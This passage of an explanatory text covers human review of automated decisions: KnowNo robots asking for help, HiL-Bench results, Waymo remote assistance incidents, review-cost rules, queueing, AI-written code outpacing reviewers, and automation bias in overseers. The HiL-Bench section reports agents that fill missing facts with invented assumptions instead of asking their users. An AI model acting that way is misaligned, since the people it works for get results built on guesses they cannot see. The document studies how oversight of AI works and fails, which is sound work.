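The guarantee no longer holds when the data change. After the hospital chain redesigns its letters, a new claim no longer comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, and its result may land above the 95th far more often than 5% of the time. The software will keep producing sets that show no sign of the change, so the only way to detect it is to check new claims.

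### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds an option E for anything not listed. The model gives each letter a probability, and the program removes the options whose probability is below the cut-off. The robot acts if one option is left. If several are left, it presents them to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

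In the kitchen tests, the model's plans were right in 62% of trials when the robot never asked for help. KnowNo raised this to 87%, with the robot asking in 67% of trials. With a simpler method, which added up the model's raw probabilities until they reached a chosen total, the robot had to ask in 81% of trials to do equally well. On a sorting task with several steps and a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo reached the target, but the robot asked for help at some point in 92% of trials, so a person had to stand by almost all the time.

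When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an older model that favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the system still reached its target rate but needed help in 86% of cases. With this kind of trigger, a weaker model leads to a longer queue rather than more mistakes, which is useful as long as the office can staff the queue.

In a task with several steps, what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next, so the steps are not independent samples. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences and scored each one by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct action at any step. Their guarantee also assumes that the person always gives the right answer.

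### Whether agents ask when they should

KnowNo uses a separate program with a tested cut-off to decide when to ask a person, but many newer systems leave that decision to the model. An agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor) can often send its user a question whenever it generates one. Being able to ask matters most when information is missing. If a letter doesn't state the date of treatment, even a better model can't find it there, so a person has to supply it.

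In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they removed three to five necessary facts or made them vague, or added contradictions. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents had a tool that supplied a missing fact when they asked specifically about it. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the facts at the start, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

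The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and filled the rest with assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, asking about 61%, but missing even one gap is enough to fail a task. If a task had four gaps and the model had an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it would ask about all four only 14% of the time.

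Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A system that allows questions only at the start will therefore miss most of what its agent needs to ask. Every task in the benchmark requires questions, so it can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone over a fully specified task.

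Two earlier tests cited in *AgentAbstain* (2026) support the same conclusion. In one, ten models asked for too little clarification, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details for a tool instead of asking for them.

How readily a model escalates is also hard to predict. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the confidence level below which models escalated a case instead of deciding it. This threshold differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two sizes of the same model. Some models overestimated their accuracy while a larger or smaller version underestimated its own. An insurer that upgrades its model may therefore change how many claims reach its staff, even if it changes no settings.

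Developers can correct this behaviour. Models in the same study made nearly optimal choices when their instructions stated the penalties for errors and escalations and they had time to reason, and further training improved their choices. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions. After Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it had not trained on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) mathematically analyses agents that escalate to a stronger model, a cheaper step that could come before a person. It found that the method's success depends on how well the agent's running estimate of its own success is calibrated.

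### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a driverless taxi's software meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request for help to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the car's surroundings on a screen and replies with information or advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for roughly 43 vehicles. A recall in June covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles, so the ratio may have changed since.

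So few people can serve so many cars because they answer requests rather than watch the cars. Each person waits in a pool, answers one request, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The cars also rarely depend on the answer. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a letter that its software sends requests even in some situations where it could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote to the senator that a truck must stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Designers can make a trigger much more sensitive when an unanswered request does no harm.

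Outsiders can't tell how well these triggers work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies whose replies it examined refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Even that figure would leave out the times a car should have requested help and didn't.

Two sets of incidents show how such a system can fail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American accident investigator, the software asked a remote assistance agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The system had flagged the right case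 and sent the right question, but the person answered incorrectly, a possibility that KnowNo's guarantee does not cover.

A trigger based on the software's own uncertainty can't respond to a road closure that the software hasn't recognised. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report doesn't state whether any of the cars requested help.

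Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, slower driving where the software detects a possible one, and operational changes to identify planned closures, a check against outside facts. Despite these changes, in November three more cars entered a closure near Burlingame, and California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. The state's order is a fixed rule that applies to every freeway trip, however confident the software is.

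### Confident errors pass

Any trigger that relies on signs of error will miss errors that show none. In the risk-coverage table, 18 errors remain after staff have read 1,800 payments. They are among 7,200 payments that the score gives a 0.25% chance of error, which is accurate for that group. Staff would have to read an average of 400 of these payments to find each error.

Combining triggers helps when they miss different errors. If one trigger misses 20% of errors and another independently misses 20%, together they miss 4%. But triggers often miss the same errors because the causes overlap. In the letter where the model reads $1,480 as $1,840, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and 20 repeated runs agree because each reads the same smudged print. The letter has the usual design, and the amount is within the hospital's normal range. No trigger sends the letter to a person,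 and the insurer overpays by $360.

A fixed rule would have sent the same misreading to a clerk if it had occurred in a large payment or a refusal. For small payments the insurer needs an audit sample, which also lets it estimate how many confident errors are getting through.

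## What a review costs and which cases are worth it

The insurer still has to choose a threshold for its trigger, which depends on how much a review costs and how much loss it prevents. The loss prevented depends heavily on the reviewer. A clerk who misses most errors prevents less loss than one who catches them, but costs as much per claim.

### The review rule

As before, p is the chance that an output is wrong and L is the loss if nobody catches the error, so the expected loss without a review is p × L.

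Let c be the review cost and d the catch rate. A review then leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. If reviewers make a wrongful override on a share f of correct outputs, and each one causes a loss of K, this adds (1 − p) × f × K. With a review, the expected cost is therefore:

c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × K

A review is worthwhile if this total is less than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the rule. Review a case when:

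p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs, including the reviewer's own mistakes. If reviewers never change a correct output, f is zero and the threshold is p = c / (d × L). With a $5 review, a $400 loss and a catch rate of 70%, the threshold is 5/280, or about 1.8%. Reviewing a claim with a 4% chance of error prevents $11.20 of loss on average, which is more than the $5 the review costs.

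Wrongful overrides raise the threshold to (c + f × K) / (d × L + f × K). If clerks wrongly change 1% of correct amounts (f) and each such change costs $400 (K), the threshold rises from 1.8% to 3.2%. If they wrongly change 2%, it rises to 4.5%, and the same claim is no longer worth reviewing. Even a free review can cause more loss than it prevents. When f is 1%, reviewing a claim with a 0.5% chance of error prevents $1.40 of loss on average and causes $3.98.

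### Chow's rule and Deming's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow derived a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should withhold its answer. A later paper by Chow, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), expresses the rule in terms of costs. The machine withholds its answer when the probability of the likeliest category is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of withholding − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

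If a correct answer costs nothing, t is c/L. The chance of error p is 1 minus the probability of the most likely category, so the machine withholds its answer when p > c/L. This is the review rule with d = 1 and f = 0. Chow gave every withheld answer the same fixed cost, whatever happened in the rescan or manual inspection that followed. For the insurer, this rule would put the threshold at 5/400, or 1.25%. Allowing for clerks who catch only 70% of errors raises it to 1.8%.

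Chow also proved that t is the rate at which errors fall as the machine withholds more answers. At a threshold of 1.25%, the next 1,000 cases sent to people would contain about 12 errors. The riskiest cases go first, so each further batch contains fewer errors, and removing the last few errors takes many reviews. If the machine's probabilities are exact, its owner can calculate the error rate from the share of answers withheld at each threshold, without identifying any errors. But the calculation fails for confident errors, because their stated probabilities are wrong.

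The rule also works when some errors are more serious than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the system withholds an answer when the expected loss from giving it is at least c. A $3,600 overpayment then counts ten times as much as a $360 one.

Factories faced the same choice with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from *Out of the Crisis* by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Suppose inspecting one part costs k1 and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs k2. Inspecting every part is cheapest if the share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and inspecting none is cheapest if it is below.

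In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, while repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. The break-even share was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. The company still tested all 60 circuits in each set, which wasted nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even share was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheapest.

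Deming's rule is to inspect every part or none, because the inspector can't tell one part from another before testing it. Every part has the same chance of being bad, so if one inspection pays for itself, they all do. The rule assumes that the supplier's process is stable, so somebody has to keep testing a few samples to check this even after routine inspection stops. Papadakis, who worked on manufacturing quality and inspection, applied the rule to several real processes and found that it matched what the factories did. Deming wanted factories to improve each process until full inspection became unnecessary, but several of them failed to do so over a long period and had to keep inspecting every part.

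A trigger sorts claims into groups with different chances of error. The insurer can then apply Deming's reasoning to each group separately and do better than by reviewing every claim or none.

### Reviewing 10,000 claims

The table shows how much difference this makes across the day's 10,000 claims, assuming that each uncaught error costs $400, each review costs $5 and there are no wrongful overrides. The trigger sorts the claims into three bands, which together contain the 200 silent errors. The last two columns show the gain from reviewing a whole band, net of review costs.

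| Chance of error | Claims | Errors | Cost of reviewing all | Net gain at a 70% catch rate | Net gain at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 100 | $2,500 | $25,500 | $2,940 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | $7,500 | $9,300 | −$4,236 |
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 | $40,000 | −$28,800 | −$37,824 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 200 | $50,000 | $6,000 | −$39,120 |

At a catch rate of 70%, a claim is worth reviewing if its chance of error is above about 1.8%. The average claim has a 2% chance of error, so without a trigger, the insurer should review every claim and would gain $6,000 a day. With the trigger, it should review only the upper two bands and would gain $34,800 a day. The trigger is worth the difference, $28,800 a day, all of which comes from not reviewing the other 8,000 claims.

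The 13.6% in the last column is the catch rate from an experiment in which people approved the actions of AI agents. At that rate the threshold rises to about 9.2%. Only the top band is worth reviewing, and reviewing it gains the insurer $2,940 a day. Reviewing everything loses $39,120, although the staff still stop about 27 errors.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest catch rate at which each band is worth reviewing, c / (p × L). This is 6.25% for the top band, about 31% for the middle band and 250% for the bottom band. Reviewing the bottom band would therefore cost more than the errors even if the reviewer caught every one. An insurer that doesn't know its catch rate can still be sure that the bottom band isn't worth reviewing, and fairly sure that the top band is, but it needs to measure the rate to decide about the middle band.

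Doubling the catch rate d is worth more than halving the review cost c. Both changes lower the threshold equally, but the average gain per reviewed case is twice as large with the doubled catch rate. At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing a claim from the top band gains $5.88 on average. Halving the cost raises this to $8.38, and doubling the catch rate raises it to $16.76.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong, but a person may find the same cases hard. If the model misreads 20% of smudged letters and clerks misread 18%, sending these letters to a clerk saves only 2% × $400, or $8 per letter. If the model misjudges 10% of claims under an unusual policy clause and clerks who know the clause misjudge 1%, sending them these claims saves $36 each, although the model is wrong half as often as it is on the smudged letters.

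Learning to defer is a family of methods that account for both the model's error rate and the person's. A program learns from past cases to estimate the expected loss if the model decides and the expected loss if a person does. It adds the cost of the person's time, c, to the second and assigns the case to whichever has the lower total. If the model's chance of error is p, the person's is q, and an error by either causes a loss of L, the case goes to the person when (p − q) × L > c. In learning to defer, the person decides the case from scratch, whereas in the review rule they check an existing output.

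Training such a program normally requires decisions from every available expert on every training case. With 10,000 past claims and three clerks, that means 30,000 decisions, or $150,000 at $5 each. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper method, which consults at most one expert per case and chooses cases where the remaining candidate rules disagree most. Across several datasets, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the consultations.

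Even a perfectly trained system of this kind can fail to use what people know, because it has to choose between the model's answer and the person's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives a simple example. There are four possible answers, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which one is right. The model sees only the first fact, and the expert sees only the second.

In the claims office, the model's input might show whether a patient stayed overnight, while a clerk who phoned the hospital knows whether the cause was an accident. Suppose each of the four combinations has its own tariff. The model and the clerk can each rule out two tariffs but have to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between their answers can raise the insurer's expected accuracy above 50%. If the clerk adds the accident information to the model's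 input, the model has both facts and is right every time.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose asking the person for information and letting a second model combine it with the rest of the case. The person might supply a missing fact, a measure of their own certainty or a full written report. When the person gave more than a bare answer, this method did better than learning to defer in their experiments. It could also reduce c, since stating one fact may take a clerk less time than deciding a claim.

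The counterexample is extreme because neither side's fact is useful to the other until somebody combines them. Clerks who have only the letter the model has can't contribute another fact. But clerks often know things that aren't in the file, and a screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" gives them no way to add that information.

### When there are too few reviewers

At a 70% catch rate, 2,000 claims a day are worth reviewing. At six minutes each, the reviews take 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time staff. An insurer with fewer people has to rank the claims by how much loss a review would prevent, p × d × L, and work down the list.

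With five reviewers, each reading 80 claims a day, the office can review 400 claims a day, all from the top band. Reviewing one more claim would prevent $56 of loss and cost $5, for a net gain of $51, so a sixth reviewer would add $4,080 a day. With 12 reviewers, the next claim comes from the middle band and the net gain from reviewing it is only $6.20, so a thirteenth reviewer would add $496 a day. A twenty-sixth reviewer would start on the bottom band and reduce the office's net gain by $288 a day.

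Pugnana and colleagues prove that this kind of cut-off is optimal when people can review only a fixed share of cases. The system should send a case to a person only if the expected gain exceeds the cut-off, which is set so that people can review every case above it. If too few cases would benefit from review to fill the available capacity, the cut-off is zero and some capacity goes unused.

Ranking by p alone would put a small claim with a 20% chance of error ahead of a $50,000 payment with a 2% chance, although reviewing the payment prevents $700 of loss and reviewing the claim prevents $56. When some reviews take longer than others, the insurer should rank by loss prevented per minute. If the large payment takes two hours to check, a clerk could review 20 such small claims in that time and prevent $1,120 of loss.

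An office whose reviewers are busy all the time has another problem, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the standard model of a queue with one server, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average review time and ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. With six-minute reviews, the wait is 6 minutes at half load, 24 minutes at 80%, 54 minutes at 90% and almost two hours at 95%. At 99% it is nearly ten hours. At full load the queue keeps growing, so 25 reviewers are too few for 2,000 claims a day, even though the hours add up.

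Sharing one queue among many reviewers greatly shortens the wait. In the same model, with 25 reviewers at 95% load, a case waits about three and a half minutes on average in a shared queue, compared with almost two hours if each reviewer has their own. This is a reason not to assign one clerk to each hospital unless the clerk's knowledge of that hospital raises the catch rate enough to make up for the longer wait.

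Each case sent for review also delays the cases behind it. For a single reviewer at 90% load, an extra case spends an average of one hour in the system but adds ten hours to the total time across all cases. If an hour's delay costs the claimant $1, the total cost of the review is $15 rather than $5. The threshold then rises from 1.8% to 5.4%, and the middle band is no longer worth reviewing.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a rule for language models backed by a limited number of experts. The system sends an answer to an expert when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes later. In the paper's tests, a review cost a quarter as much as an error, so a 25% chance of error would have justified a review if there were no waiting. With waiting costs included, the chance had to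 be at least 31%, and the threshold rose as the queue grew.

The system also had to estimate the model's reliability using only the cases it sent to experts. If the first few answers an expert checks at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy at that level and stop sending those answers for review. It then gets no more evidence to correct the estimate. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues had the system assume the lowest accuracy still plausible given the evidence so far, so that it sends more cases at first and fewer as results come in.

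One study measured a model's confidence by the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, a system that relied on this measure did about as well as the study's main method. On medical questions, the measure was a poor guide to correctness. The larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and relying on the measure led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning method. The models were small, and the experts in these tests never made mistakes, so an office with real reviewers should expect less benefit from each review.

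### AI-written code and its reviewers

Software companies have run into the shortage of reviewers on a large scale. Developers normally submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. They reached that target after ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

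The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical change also became longer, from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mostly by automating:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |
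| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Another half or so had only silent approvals from people, without any comment, and that share hardly changed.

Careful review still increased in absolute terms. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the total tripled, so the number with a comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra pull requests were approved quickly or handled by machines.

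He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed, failures in service and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company may also have applied the AI label more often to safer changes. So although the study is strong evidence that reviewing capacity ran short, it measured p, d and L only very indirectly and is weak evidence about how much harm the shortage did.

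Letting a third of changes through without human review makes sense under the review rule if those are the changes with the lowest p × L. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip review, and set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets.

An automated reviewer can also pick out cases worth human review from a group that would otherwise not be worth reviewing. Suppose the insurer has a second model check the 8,000 claims in the bottom band at two cents each. It flags 12 of the 40 wrong claims (30%) and about 80 of the correct ones (1%). The flagged claims have a 13% chance of error, far above the 1.8% threshold. If clerks read these 92 claims and catch 70% of the errors, they save $3,360. Their time costs $460 and the second model costs $160, so the insurer gains about $2,740, compared with a loss of $28,800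 if clerks reviewed the whole band.

### When the chance of error is uncertain

The rule depends on p, which nobody knows exactly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each category, which can compensate if the model is overconfident about some categories but not others. The insurer could set a separate threshold for each type of treatment.

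Many mistakes in p don't matter, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, applying Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold p is on. If a claim's true chance of error is 20% and the system estimates 12%, the claim still goes to a clerk. Small mistakes near the threshold also cost little. At a 70% catch rate, skipping a claim with a true p of 2% loses an average of only $0.60, while skipping one with a true p of 20% because the model's estimate was too low loses an average of $51. The insurer should therefore worry less about estimating p precisely than about whether some high-risk claims are getting very low scores.

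### Rare disasters

Suppose a wrong output could cost $10 million, for example by triggering a mass payment to the wrong accounts. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and a $5 review is worthwhile. But the insurer can't learn such a small p from experience. After 10,000 such outputs without a disaster, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit), which would make a review with a 70% catch rate worth over $2,000, or so low that the review would be worth almost nothing.

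The expected loss is also the wrong guide when a loss could bankrupt the insurer. A company with $5 million in reserves may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk of losing $10 million, as its customers do when they buy insurance. It is safer to require review of such cases whatever the estimated p, as the insurer already does for large payments.

Review alone may not be enough. With a catch rate of 70%, three disasters in ten still get past the reviewer, and with 13.6%, more than eight in ten do. Reducing L, the loss from a single error, is often more effective. If the software can't release more than $100,000 at a time without separate authorisation, and stops until somebody has checked each release, a single error costs at most 1% as much. The limit still applies when the reviewer is tired and the model's confidence is high.

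### Harms that have no price

Some losses fall on people outside the organisation that applies the rule. If the insurer wrongly refuses a $400 claim and the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer is $400 better off. If it counted only its own losses, it would find that reviewing refusals never pays. L has to include the patient's loss, part of which may be pain, worry or a missed chance of treatment, and these have no agreed price.

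Instead of assigning a cost to each review, the owner can set a limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares Chow's approach with two that do this. In the bounded-improvement model, the owner sets the highest acceptable error rate among automatic decisions, and the system handles as many cases as it can within that limit. In the bounded-coverage model, the owner sets the smallest share of cases the system must handle itself, and the system keeps its errors as low as possible. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes both as options when the cost of rejection is undefined or unavailable.

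If the insurer allows at most 0.5% of unreviewed claims to be wrong, it has to send the upper two bands to human reviewers. If it can afford to review only 5% of claims, it sends only the top band. Neither limit accounts for errors the reviewers miss. If they review the upper two bands and catch 70% of the errors, they miss 48, and another 40 remain among the unreviewed claims, so 0.88% of all claims are still wrong. At a 13.6% catch rate, the figure is about 1.8%, even though the insurer still meets its 0.5% limit.

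A limit also implies a price for preventing an error, even if nobody has stated one. At a 70% catch rate, reviewing the middle band costs about $179 for each error caught, and reviewing the bottom band costs about $1,429. An insurer that stops after the middle band is treating an error in the remaining claims as worth less than $1,429 to prevent. That may be reasonable for a $400 overpayment, but it is much harder to defend if some of those claims are refusals of urgent treatment.

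## Why reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far have used a fixed catch rate, such as 70% or 13.6%. In practice the rate depends on how often the component is wrong, how long the reviewer has been working and what they expect to find. Psychologists have studied these influences since the 1940s, first in radar operators and pilots and more recently in people who check AI output.

### Following a wrong suggestion

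Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it, as when a clerk pays a duplicate invoice that the model missed. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a clerk might approve the model's figure of $1,840 with the hospital's letter for $1,480 open on the screen.

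In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested both in a flight simulation, described in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and what to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

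Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They caught only the remaining 35% or so. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

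A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because in those cases there was no instruction on the screen to check.

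Professionals make commission errors too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all the experience groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell in every group, to 20% for the least experienced radiologists, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced.

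Language models have the same effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues) reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered their scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so such training doesn't prevent the effect. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

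The task in *Bias in the Loop* is closer to the insurer's. Its 2,784 participants looked at tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and checked whether an AI had extracted a value correctly. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Some participants had to supply the right value whenever they flagged a wrong one, and they accepted more wrong values than those who only had to flag them. Some of what looks like misplaced trust may therefore be reluctance to do the extra work of correcting an error.

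### Complacency about steady automation

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has seemed to work well. A complacent person may not look at the system's suggestion at all, whereas automation bias can affect someone who does.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and alternated between a high and a low share every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one.

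When monitoring was the only task, people detected these failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. An overseer with another task tends to give more attention to whichever task seems to need it, and an automated system that behaves the same way all day rarely seems to need attention.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a design that depends on somebody watching can fail. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying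 her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back hard braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to prevent emergency stops after false alarms.

The design relied on the operator to cover such cases. She had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching a phone was her own failing, but the NTSB also criticised Uber. The task was dull, and the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors also rarely reviewed the camera recordings of operators.

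### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for submarines missed more and more of them as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like hand move in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies. Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

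In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports both findings and describes a long dispute about what declines.

The dispute uses signal detection theory, which here assumes that each claim gives the clerk some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong claims look more suspicious on average, but they overlap with correct ones, so the clerk needs a cut-off above which to change a claim. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie, and the criterion is where the clerk puts the cut-off. A clerk who catches fewer errors in the afternoon may have become worse at telling the groups apart, may now demand stronger evidence before changing a claim, or may have stopped looking at some claims.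 Many experiments found a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while some fast or demanding tasks seemed to reduce sensitivity too. *The vigilance decrement* notes that recent work has questioned whether even those tasks reduce it.

Most of this research used brief signals that people had to notice while waiting, so it applies more directly to a supervisor who watches payments scroll past than to a clerk who has to open and decide each claim. But requiring an action doesn't guarantee attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) notes that making operators write a log is an old method of keeping them alert, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

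### Errors that are rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even early in a shift. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and require more evidence before they report a find.

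The effect can be much larger for some kinds of rare item. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the difference may be because players were less familiar with the rarest items. A clerk could become good at spotting swapped digits, which turn up every day, and still miss a claim filed under the wrong patient.

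Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that studies have found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. In another laboratory test, people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last answer, which suggests they had responded too quickly rather than failed to see the target.

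### Why a better model can have a worse overseer

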